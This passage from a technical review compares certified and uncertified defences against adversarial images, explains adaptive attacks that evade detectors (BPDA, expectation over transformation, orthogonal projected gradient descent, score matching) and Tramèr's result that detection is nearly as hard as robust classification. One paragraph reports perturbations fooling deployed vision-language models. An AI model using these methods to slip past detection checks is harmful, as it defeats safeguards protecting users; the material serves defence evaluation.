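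The share of images that a defence can certify depends heavily on the classifier. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (November 2026) applies PatchCleanser to German road signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images, because masks often changed the predicted sign. Training the same classifiers on masked images raised this to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on genuine images fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The test used 2,000 images and one training run per setting, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. McCoyd and colleagues also found that their defence was extremely ineffective without training on masked images.

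Researchers are also extending the proofs to other tasks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) covers classifiers that give one image several labels, such as "car" and "bicycle" for a street scene.

### Proofs against better measured results

Uncertified defences often perform better in tests, which is the practical objection to certified ones. Zheng and colleagues compared both kinds in their 2025 benchmark, placing one patch from the T-SEA attack in each image. The table gives average precision for detecting people.

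| Defence | Proof | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32.20 | 43.67 |
| DetectorGuard | Yes | 68.50 | 70.63 |
| ObjectSeeker | Yes | 69.16 | 71.45 |
| NutNet | No | 87.42 | 86.12 |

An engineer who expected only attacks like T-SEA would choose NutNet, which also needs much less computation than ObjectSeeker. Advocates of certification reply that NutNet's score of 87.42 holds only for the attack tested, which was not designed to defeat NutNet. Nothing establishes how low the score could fall against a better attack.

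But ObjectSeeker's 69.16 is also a measured result against T-SEA, not a guarantee. Its guarantee is the certified recall, which is much lower for patches on the object. The two measures also define a correct detection differently. Average precision usually requires a box with an IoU of at least 0.5, so a box around the visible half of a person may satisfy the certificate and still count as a miss. The benchmark therefore shows that certification has a large practical disadvantage against a known attack, but it does not measure how much protection the proof adds against unknown attacks.

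### Where the guarantees stop

PatchCleanser's proof holds only if the patch is no larger than the defender assumed. A sticker that covers 2% of the image covers about 8% once the car is half as far away. Defenders can assume a larger patch, but they then certify fewer images. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of ImageNet images against a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, and 20.5% against one of 112 × 112, which is a quarter of the image.

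The shape of the patch also affects certified accuracy. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal needed masks for six shapes to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, from squares to strips one pixel high. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for square patches alone.

Defending against more than one patch requires combinations of masks. For two patches, 36 masks form 630 pairs, and the proof requires checking combinations of up to four masks. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of the ImageNet sample against two 1% patches, compared with 63.2% against one 2% patch. For detectors, there are so many possible positions that Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues checked only one in 2,500 pairs of positions on 200 images, so their certified recall of 5.1% for two patches on the object is only an estimate.

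Masking offers no guarantee against a faint change to every pixel, because every masked copy still contains altered pixels. Proofs for such changes use different methods. Masking also offers no guarantee against adversarial clothing, which is too large to mask. The certified defences in the 2023 survey cover only classification, object detection and segmentation. None of them proves that a car will stay in its lane. That would also require guarantees for tracking, planning and control.

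## The case against detectors: the attacker can target the check too

Most output-side checks come with no proof that they work, so the evidence for them comes from tests against particular attacks. Sceptics point out that a check computes its score from the same pixels that the attacker controls. An attacker who knows the check can therefore search for an image that causes the perception model to make an error and also keeps the score below the threshold.

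Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, turned this argument into a method. They merged a classifier with N classes and a separate detector network into a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial":

$$G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i \;\; (i \le N), \qquad G(x)_{N+1} = \big(Z_D(x) + 1\big)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

Here Z_F(x)_i is the classifier's raw score for class i, and Z_D(x) is the detector's raw score, which is positive when the detector flags the image. Suppose the highest class score is 8, for "cat". If Z_D is 0.5, the extra class has the highest score, 12. If Z_D is −0.25, the extra class scores only 6, and G labels the image "cat". Any image that G labels "cat" has therefore passed the detector, so an ordinary attack on G fools both networks at once.

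One detector caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker targeted the detector as well as the classifier, the attack succeeded on every image, and the average L2 distance between the altered images and the originals rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

### The combined objective

Evaluators often use a weighted sum instead of a merged classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, tested a detector that engineers can transfer from one classifier to another, using an objective of this form:

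$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; L_{\text{cls}}(x+\delta,\,y) \;-\; \lambda\, L_{\text{det}}(x+\delta)$$

L_cls is the classification loss, L_det grows as the detector gets closer to flagging an attack, and λ sets the balance between them. If λ is too small, the attack produces wrong labels that the detector flags. If λ is too large, the image passes the detector but keeps its correct label.

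The gradients for fooling the classifier and evading the detector can conflict. A step that pushes the classifier towards a wrong class may also make the image look more suspicious, so progress on one goal undoes progress on the other. Defenders often present this conflict as a source of protection, as in the BEYOND paper. Sceptics see it mainly as a difficulty for the search. Gradients that conflict at one image do not rule out another image, within the same perturbation budget, that meets both goals.

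Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues designed an attack for this situation in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). It works on one goal at a time and removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. For a step against the detector, the calculation is:

$$g_{\text{det}}^{\perp} = g_{\text{det}} - \frac{g_{\text{det}} \cdot g_{\text{cls}}}{\lVert g_{\text{cls}} \rVert^2}\; g_{\text{cls}}$$

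A small step in this direction makes the detector less likely to flag the image and leaves the classification loss almost unchanged. The attacker switches between the goals depending on whether the current image is already misclassified, so does not have to choose λ.

### Rounding steps and random defences

Many checks include an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) proposed the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around such operations. The attacker computes the gradient as if the operation were a similar smooth function. This makes each step of the attack slightly wrong, but the attack still makes progress over many steps. The workaround that Liu, Levine and colleagues used against JPEG compression is a simple case of BPDA.

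A random defence gives a different gradient on every run. The attacker can average the gradients from n random draws r₁ to rₙ, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x)\big)$$

For this, the attacker needs to know how the defence draws its random values, but not which values it will draw next. One defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its developers said that attacking all the possible patterns was computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0% with EOT, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

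### Gradient masking

An attack can fail because the budget allows no adversarial example, or because gradient masking keeps the search from finding one.

The k-winners-take-all defence deliberately masks gradients by keeping only the largest values in each layer of the network, so that tiny changes to the image make the output jump. Its developers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for a CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at every step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinary classifier and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The masking had also undermined the adversarial training, which needs strong attacks to train on.

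Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect the attack:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats an attack with many steps | The longer search should do at least as well |
| An attack without gradients beats one with full access | Full access includes everything the weaker attacker has |
| An attack with no size limit fails on some images | The attacker could replace the whole image |
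| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed | They exist, and the search should have found them |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | It allows every change that the smaller budget allowed |

The third sign is especially useful for detectors. With no limit on the size of the change, an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a genuine picture of a cat, and the check would accept it about as often as it accepts any genuine image. If an unlimited attack fails much more often than the check rejects genuine images, the attack's search method is inadequate.

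Athalye and colleagues also argue that making a defence take ten times as long to attack does not make it more robust. The same objection applies to PAD, which is slow to attack.

### The re-evaluations of 2017, 2018 and 2020

Three studies tested published defences with attacks designed for each one.

| Study | Defences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Ten detectors from seven papers | An attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten |
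| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Nine defences without proofs from one leading conference (ICLR) | Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Thirteen defences from three leading conferences | The attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen |

Carlini and Wagner considered attackers who knew nothing about the detector, attackers who knew how its developers had trained it, and attackers who had the trained detector itself. Several detectors did badly even against attackers who knew nothing about them. One detector, which uses the inner features of a CIFAR-10 classifier, had caught 99% of attacks made with two older methods. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version the researchers could train caught 81% of attacks and wrongly flagged 28% of genuine images.

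Another detector worked because of a quirk of the data. It used principal component analysis, which breaks an image into patterns ranked by how much they vary across the dataset, and it flagged images with unusual amounts of the lowest-ranked patterns. On handwritten digits, these patterns lay almost entirely in the border pixels, which are nearly always black in genuine images and slightly brighter in attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, genuine and attacked images no longer differed in this way.

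The most resistant of the ten was a form of prediction-consistency check. It runs the classifier about 30 times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and flags the image if the predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a merged classifier like G, and the check still caught 60% of the attacks. They traced the failures to the attack's objective. The variation score came from softmax probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single weighting suited the whole search. They then took a fixed set of random versions of the network and searched for an image that all of them would label with the target class. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, so the first attack had made the check look much stronger than it was.

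The dropout check did make attacks harder. The average L2 distance between original and altered images rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on handwritten digits, where the changes were becoming visible. On CIFAR-10 it grew about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner called the dropout check the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

The 2018 study is mainly evidence about gradient masking, because eight of the nine defences it tested tried to classify attacked images correctly rather than detect them. The ninth, a detection method, missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about it. The two defences that did not rely on masked gradients both used adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

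Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences whose developers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all thirteen defences they examined, usually with attacks simpler than the developers' own. The developers of twelve accepted the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

These results are strong, but they apply less widely than the totals suggest. All three studies concentrated on attackers who can alter any part of the input directly, whereas someone with a projector has much less control over what the camera records. Most of the image tests used small pictures, and none of the studies tested a lane verifier or a committee for phantom signs. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result does not estimate how often defences fail in general.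 They did, however, report every defence they had originally selected.

### How one detector fell from 71% to 0%

One of the thirteen, *The Odds Are Odd* (Roth and colleagues, 2019), closely resembles the checks that compare altered copies of an image. It assumes that attacked images are less robust to noise than genuine ones. For the predicted class y and every other class i, it measures how much random noise η narrows the gap between their raw scores:

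$$\text{score}_i(x) = \big(z_y(x) - z_i(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z_y(x+\eta) - z_i(x+\eta)\big]$$

The detector flags the image if the gap to any class shrinks by more than a threshold. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They also tested it against attacks designed to survive the noise, using PGD combined with EOT, and these rarely succeeded.

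Tramèr and colleagues looked at the two halves of the formula separately. The score can be high because the label is fragile under noise, or because the classifier was unusually confident to begin with. The invented numbers below illustrate this for different attacks, with a threshold of 1.

| Image | Gap without noise | Average gap with noise | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine dog | 5.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | No |
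| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.2 | −1.2 | 1.4 | Yes |
| PGD attack | 32.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 | Yes |
| Attack that copies a genuine cat's scores | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 | No |

The Carlini–Wagner image is barely past the class boundary, so noise reverses its label. PGD makes the confidence gap so large that even a modest proportional drop exceeds the detector's threshold. Adding EOT to PGD makes the label more stable but does not reduce the excessive confidence.

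The researchers therefore changed what the attack was trying to achieve. They picked a genuine image x_t from another class and searched for a small change to x that would reproduce its raw scores:

$$\min_{x'}\; \lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version of the detector that needed more computation, with ten sources of noise, caught 10%. The researchers then applied EOT to the new objective so that the scores would also match under noise. Detection fell to 0%, and the detector flagged attacked images less often than genuine ones. Hosseini and colleagues had independently found a very similar attack in 2019.

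Roth and colleagues used a standard tool for random defences but kept an objective that produced suspicious images. Most existing attacks produce images that are too close to a decision boundary or that the classifier labels too confidently, and a detector can score well by recognising these traits. Tramèr and colleagues expected their own attack to fail if the detector were combined with an adversarially trained classifier, because it is hard to copy another class's scores on such a classifier.

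### The defenders' reply

Developers now put their own detectors through harder tests. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, start from the idea that an attack's effect grows sharply at a few layers of the network. They measured how much a change to the image grew from one layer to the next, across twelve combinations of dataset and model. The growth exceeded the normal range at at least one layer in 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of genuine images after a harmless change such as cropping.

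Their detector combines two scores. For the recovery score, small networks trained on genuine images try to rebuild the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer. The score is high if the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. The output score is a prediction-consistency check. It alters the image slightly and measures how much the prediction changes relative to the internal features. The detector converts both scores to a common scale, on which genuine images follow a standard normal distribution, and adds their squares:

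$$RLT(x) = RT_{\text{norm}}(x)^2 + LT_{\text{norm}}(x)^2$$

When attackers targeted only the classifier, the RLT detector had an AUC of 0.9999 for AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and 0.96 for Square Attack, which uses no gradients. RLT needs no attacked images for training and adds about 1.5 times the classifier's parameters, compared with 11.9 times for the BEYOND detector.

Yun and colleagues then attacked the classifier and the detector together, using BPDA to approximate gradients where they would otherwise stop. They counted an image as protected unless the classifier mislabelled it and the detector raised no alarm. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images protected, counting only those the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The third column, added here for comparison, gives the share a check would protect by flagging images at random if every attack fooled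 the classifier.

| Attack | False-alarm rate | Random flagging | BEYOND | RLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection, ε = 0.01 | 5% | 5% | 88.38% | 75.40% |
| Orthogonal projection, ε = 8/255 | 5% | 5% | 13.80% | 33.70% |
| Orthogonal projection, ε = 8/255 | 50% | 50% | 48.20% | 80.77% |
| Weighted sum, ε = 8/255 | 5% | 5% | | 20.72–23.39% |
| Weighted sum, ε = 8/255 | 25% | 25% | 19.45% | 44.48–54.32% |

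Both detectors do well against attacks with the smallest budget, which is some evidence for the defenders. In the same comparison, four older detectors with a 5% false-alarm rate gave no protection against the orthogonal projection attack at a budget of 8/255.

At 8/255, BEYOND did slightly worse than random flagging in two of the three comparisons. These results suggest that the attacker can usually find a perturbation that avoids the conflict that BEYOND's developers relied on. The figures come from a competing detector's developers, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

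RLT did better than random flagging throughout, but at a false-alarm rate of 5% the weighted attack still succeeded on more than three quarters of the images. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that this attack puts the detector under substantial stress. They tried λ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the largest gave the attacker the best average result at every false-alarm rate, so a larger value might have made the attack stronger.

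They also measured how much the attacker's two goals conflict. On 1,000 images that PGD had already pushed into a wrong class, the gradients for causing a wrong label and for lowering the recovery score had a median cosine of −0.762, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. This is good evidence of a conflict, but the attacker can still advance both goals at once. If the two gradients have equal length, a step along their sum advances each goal about 35% as fast as a step of the same length along that goal's own gradient. A step along the part of the recovery-score gradient that is orthogonal to the classification gradient lowers the recovery score about 65% as fast and leaves the classification loss almost unchanged. On genuine images the median cosine was only −0.031, so an attack that takes a different route from PGD might meet less conflict.

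Combining the detector with an adversarially trained classifier gave the best results, protecting more than 93% of images from the weighted attack at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Much of this protection probably comes from the classifier. With λ at 1, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increased the protected share by only 0.11 percentage points. BEYOND also reached 93.20% with an adversarially trained classifier, at a false-alarm rate of 25%, although it had protected only 19.45% without one. The joint attack may also have been too weak against this combination, because 93% is surprisingly high compared with the 47% accuracy that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone, although the classifiers and counting methods differ.

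### Attackers without full access

Defenders also argue that these tests unrealistically assume the attacker has the weights of both the model and the check. Apruzzese and colleagues make this point in the title of a 2023 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. A check that an expert with full access can defeat might still stop most attackers and force the rest to make larger, more visible changes.

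But an attacker without the weights can train a substitute. Carlini and Wagner split the training images in half, trained one defended classifier on each half, and attacked the second using only the weights of the first. For a classifier trained to recognise adversarial images as an extra class, 98% of the attacks transferred. The same share transferred between undefended classifiers, with only slightly smaller changes to the images. Attacks on the detector that reads inner features transferred 84% of the time, or 98% when the attacker increased the distortion by a further 28%.

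Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) extended this to deployed models in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. Using basic techniques known for years, they made perturbations on publicly available models that fooled six vision-language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with success rates from 22% to 100%. Their results show that an attacker can mislead a modern model without its weights, though the researchers did not also try to evade a separate detector.

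Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker can try many versions of an image in private and use only one that works. A defence that stops 95% of attempts then offers little protection. Repeated attempts are easiest against an online service. Attackers of a car may have to print and photograph each version, but they can also buy the car and study its software, as the Keen Lab researchers did before their sticker attack on the Tesla. Secrecy will therefore protect a check best when attackers cannot obtain a copy or test against it repeatedly.

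### Tests that would convince a sceptic

A convincing reply should make a claim precise enough for others to disprove, stating the attacker's budget, what the attacker knows and the false-alarm rate. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is stricter than the 5% at which RLT's joint tests begin.

The evaluator then has to attack the exact score the system will use, with several different objectives. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, so a standard set of attacks is not enough. For a weighted sum, the evaluator should keep raising λ until the attack gets weaker. Against a detector that looks for unusual confidence or instability, the evaluator should also try to match the scores of a genuine image.

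The results should count an image as protected only if every tested attack fails on it. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 40% of images, with no overlap. Judged by either attack alone, 60% of the images are protected, but an attacker who can use either one succeeds on 80%.

Tests for gradient masking come next, and they must include the detector. Yun and colleagues ran SimBA, an attack that uses no gradients, with 1,000 queries per image, and their system protected 97.62% of images. But SimBA used only the classifier's output and was not set up to lower the detector's score, so it could not reveal masking in the detector. A stronger test would let the attack query both the classifier and the detector. Results for the combined system should also list separately how many images kept the correct label and how many raised an alarm, to show what the detector contributed.

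The adaptive tests of checks for driving fall short of this standard. The attack on the lane verifier was optimised against the detector and the verifier in separate stages, and the attacks on the multi-task checks used substitutes for the real consistency score.

Finally, people other than the developers need to be able to attack the defence. One successful attack is enough to break it, so developers have to rule out every method, and it is hard for them to judge what their own failed attacks show. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. By 2020, the code for all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined was public or available on request, so they could study the developers' own implementations.

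## Whether detecting an attack is easier than classifying correctly

Breaking individual detectors doesn't show that the next one will fail. Many defenders expect detection to succeed eventually because it looks easier than classification. A classifier has to label an attacked photograph of a dog correctly from pixels that the attacker has changed, while a detector only has to flag the photograph as suspicious and reject it.

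Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this advantage is limited. The proof turns any detector that is robust to changes up to size ε into a classifier that is equally robust to changes up to ε/2. The classifier would be far too slow to use, but it needs no extra training data. A strong claim about detection therefore implies a strong claim about classification, which researchers have tested more thoroughly.

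### Robust risk with detection

The robust risk of a classifier is the share of images for which some change within the budget produces a wrong label. A detector, in Tramèr's sense, is a classifier that can also refuse to answer, written ⊥. Its robust risk with detection is:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x) \ne y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right]$$

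Here x is a genuine image with correct label y, x̂ is an altered version, and d is the distance between them. The bold 1 equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E denotes the average over all images.

An image counts as an error if the detector mislabels or rejects the genuine version, or if it accepts and mislabels any altered version within the budget. Rejecting an altered version is not an error, but a detector that rejects everything has a risk of 100% because it rejects every genuine image.

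### Building a classifier from a detector

The classifier runs the detector on its input and returns the label if the detector accepts. Otherwise, it searches all images within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. If there is none, it guesses.

Suppose images are points on a line, and a genuine photograph of a dog is at 0. The detector labels every point below 1 "dog", rejects points from 1 to 5, and labels every point above 5 "cat". It is robust on this photograph for ε = 4, because an attacker who moves the image by up to 4 gets either "dog" or a rejection. The classifier searches a distance of 2 in each direction.

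| Position of the altered image | Detector | Range searched | Accepted points in the range | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | dog | No search | | dog |
| 2 | rejects | 0 to 4 | Below 1, all "dog" | dog |
| 3.5 | rejects | 1.5 to 5.5 | Above 5, all "cat" | cat |

The classifier is right at 2, the limit of the guarantee, but wrong at 3.5, where the detector correctly rejects the input.

The general proof takes a genuine image x on which the detector is robust at ε, and an attacked version x̂ within ε/2 of it. If the detector accepts x̂, the label must be correct. If it rejects x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Let x′ be whichever accepted image the search finds. By the triangle inequality:

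$$d(x, x') \;\le\; d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \;=\; \varepsilon$$

So x′ is an image that an attacker with budget ε could have made from x. The detector is robust at that distance and accepted x′, so the label for x′ is correct. The classifier can fail at ε/2 only on images where the detector fails at ε, so its robust risk is no higher than the detector's.

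Error-correcting codes follow the same logic. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the result is neither codeword, so the receiver can tell that an error occurred. After one flip, as in 100, the receiver can also recover the message by choosing the nearest codeword. After two flips, the nearest codeword is the wrong one, so the code can detect two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's analogy, genuine images are the codewords and the attack is the noise.

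### The converse and its cost

The theorem also has a converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, the defender can build a detector that rejects an image whenever another image within ε/2 gets a different label. Suppose this detector accepted a wrongly labeled attacked image x̂ within ε of the original image x. Every image within ε/2 of x̂ would then get the same wrong label, including the one halfway between x̂ and x. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier must give it the correct label. This contradiction means the detector is robust at ε.

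The detector loses accuracy on genuine images. It accepts a genuine image with the right label only if the classifier correctly labels every image within ε/2 of it, so its accuracy without an attack equals the classifier's accuracy under attacks of size up to ε/2.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model there labels 93.6% of genuine images correctly, and 75.28% under attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. If a defender turned this model into a detector for a budget of 16/255, the detector would reject genuine images that the classifier labels correctly, amounting to about 18% of the test set.

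Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, found a similar trade-off for two-class problems. Improving robustness lowers performance on genuine inputs, no matter how the defender chooses which inputs to reject.

### What fourteen published detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to test whether published results were plausible. Most papers report false-alarm and miss rates, not robust risk with detection, so Tramèr estimated the claimed robust accuracy from these rates:

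$$1 - R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}} \;\ge\; 1 - (\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{error on genuine images})$$

For example, one detector from 2021 had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 4. These rates add up to 44% and may count some images twice, so its developers were claiming a robust accuracy of at least 56%. By the theorem, a slow classifier would reach 56% with a budget of 2, but the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that budget.

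The table gives some of the other results.

| Detector | Images | Budget | Claimed robust accuracy with detection (at least) | Known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues, 2018 | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Ma and Liu, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Feinman and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
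| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues, 2019 | ImageNet | L-infinity, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Miller and colleagues' result implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier achieved 30%. Either they had made a huge but unreported advance in classification, or their attacks were too weak. Tramèr thinks weak attacks are more likely, since most of the fourteen papers did not use adaptive attacks. In one paper that did, the budget for handwritten digits was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could have swapped one digit for another, so that paper's attack was clearly too weak.

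Feature squeezing implies a classifier with at least 67% accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 0.5, compared with 54% for an adversarially trained model from 2019. This 13-point gap is weaker grounds for suspicion, but Sharma and Chen had already evaded feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 with stronger versions of ordinary attacks.

All but two of the fourteen detectors, those by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues, implied a classifier better than any Tramèr could find. Tramèr describes most of these implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, though one was better by only 2 points and another by 7. Passing the test is not evidence that a detector works, because Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already reduced the detection rate of Roth and colleagues' method to 0%.

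The test also depends on how good classifiers are at the time. Ma and Liu claimed 68% accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255, which looked too high when the reference classifier reached 55% at 1/255. According to Bunzel, the best ImageNet model on RobustBench now reaches 62.12% at 4/255 and 78.80% without an attack. Its accuracy at 1/255 must lie between those figures, so 68% is no longer clearly too high. Ma and Liu's CIFAR-10 claim is still implausible, because it implies 96% accuracy at 2/255 and no CIFAR-10 model on the L-infinity leaderboard reaches 96% even on genuine images. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so a better classifier may exist elsewhere.

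### Certified detectors for faint changes

Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison because their figures don't depend on the strength of an attack. For faint changes to every pixel, these defences use bounds on the network's outputs instead of masks. Interval bound propagation starts with the lowest and highest values each pixel can take within the budget, then calculates bounds on every neuron's value, layer by layer, up to the class scores. If the correct class has the highest score for all scores within these bounds, no attack within the budget can change the label.

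Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) added an "abstain" class to such a network. As Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, explain, the defence certifies an image if this condition holds for every wrong class k:

$$\min_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \; \max(z_y - z_k,\; z_a - z_k) \;\ge\; 0$$

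Here 𝒵 is the set of scores an attacker could produce, and z_y, z_a and z_k are the scores of the correct class, the abstain class and a wrong class k. The correct class may have the highest score for some attacks and the abstain class for others, as long as a wrong class never does. Training combines the ordinary loss on genuine images with two worst-case losses, one of which accepts either the correct label or abstention.

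Tramèr compared this detector on CIFAR-10 with a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues at half the budget.

| Detector's budget | Certified detector | Classifier's budget | Certified classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

The figures agree to within two points, as we would expect if detectors could handle exactly twice the budget that classifiers can. However, both defences use interval bounds, so the match may partly reflect their shared method. Tramèr also accepts that the theorem is less informative here, because unlimited computing power would certainly help with certification. With it, a program could certify any classifier by trying every image within the budget.

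Baharlouei and colleagues later used several abstain classes because one may not capture every kind of attack. They added a penalty for unused classes because, without it, the network assigned most attacked images to only a few of the abstain classes. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a 100-step PGD attack.

| Network | Error on genuine images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, no abstain class | 50.51% | 65.23% |
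| One abstain class | 55.60% | 63.63% |
| Several abstain classes | 56.44% | 60.29% |

Using several abstain classes instead of none lowered the attack's success rate by about 5 percentage points but raised the error rate on genuine images by about 6. These networks are also much less accurate than uncertified ones, and none would be usable in a car.

### Whether more computation gives more robustness

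Tramèr's classifier is computationally infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a change of up to 4/255 allows nine possible levels for most of them. An exhaustive search would therefore cover about 9^3072 images. A defender could accept the theorem but argue that a good detector doesn't imply a good classifier that anyone could run.

Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into much better robustness. Adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, but the resulting classifiers still fail on many attacked test images, which suggests that they lack data rather than computing power. The slow classifier uses the same training data as the detector and spends its extra computation only when it receives an image, so a jump in robustness would be surprising. This argument is based on experience, and the theorem does not prove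 it.

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) give a reason to doubt it. Under several cryptographic assumptions, they prove that a defence that computes more after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model. They present this as formal support for experiments in which models became more robust when given more computation per input. But the result is part of their analysis of generative tasks, where many outputs can be correct, so it may not apply to image classifiers.

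For classification, the theory still supports Tramèr's view. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, the first version of the same paper, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved that detecting attacks and producing correct outputs are equivalent defences in their model of classification. They also constructed a generative task in which producing correct outputs is possible but detection is provably impossible, the opposite of what most defenders assume.

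### How much the option to refuse helps in practice

A factor of two in the budget is large in this field. When Tramèr wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without extra data had about 79% accuracy at 4/255 and about 67% at 8/255. By the converse, a slow detector could reach about 79% at 8/255, so the option to refuse could add about 12 points at the same budget.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, tested a practical version. Their detector, CPR, takes an adversarially trained classifier and runs PGD from each image it receives. If a change within a small radius r alters the label, CPR rejects the image. Chen and colleagues also generalised the converse to other radii. A detector that is robust at ε requires a classifier that is robust at:

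$$\varepsilon' = \max(r,\; \varepsilon - r)$$

Setting r to ε/2 gives Tramèr's factor of two. But Chen and colleagues had to set r to about 1.4/255 to reject only about 5% of the genuine CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labelled correctly. For a budget of 8/255, this makes ε′ 6.6/255, so the detector's budget is only about 1.2 times the classifier's. This ratio is approximate because PGD may miss a nearby image with a different label.

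Against a set of adaptive attacks at 8/255, CPR had a robust error with detection of 43.3%, compared with 50.0% for rejecting low-confidence images at the same target false-alarm rate. This improvement is real but much smaller than the improvements claimed for most earlier detectors.

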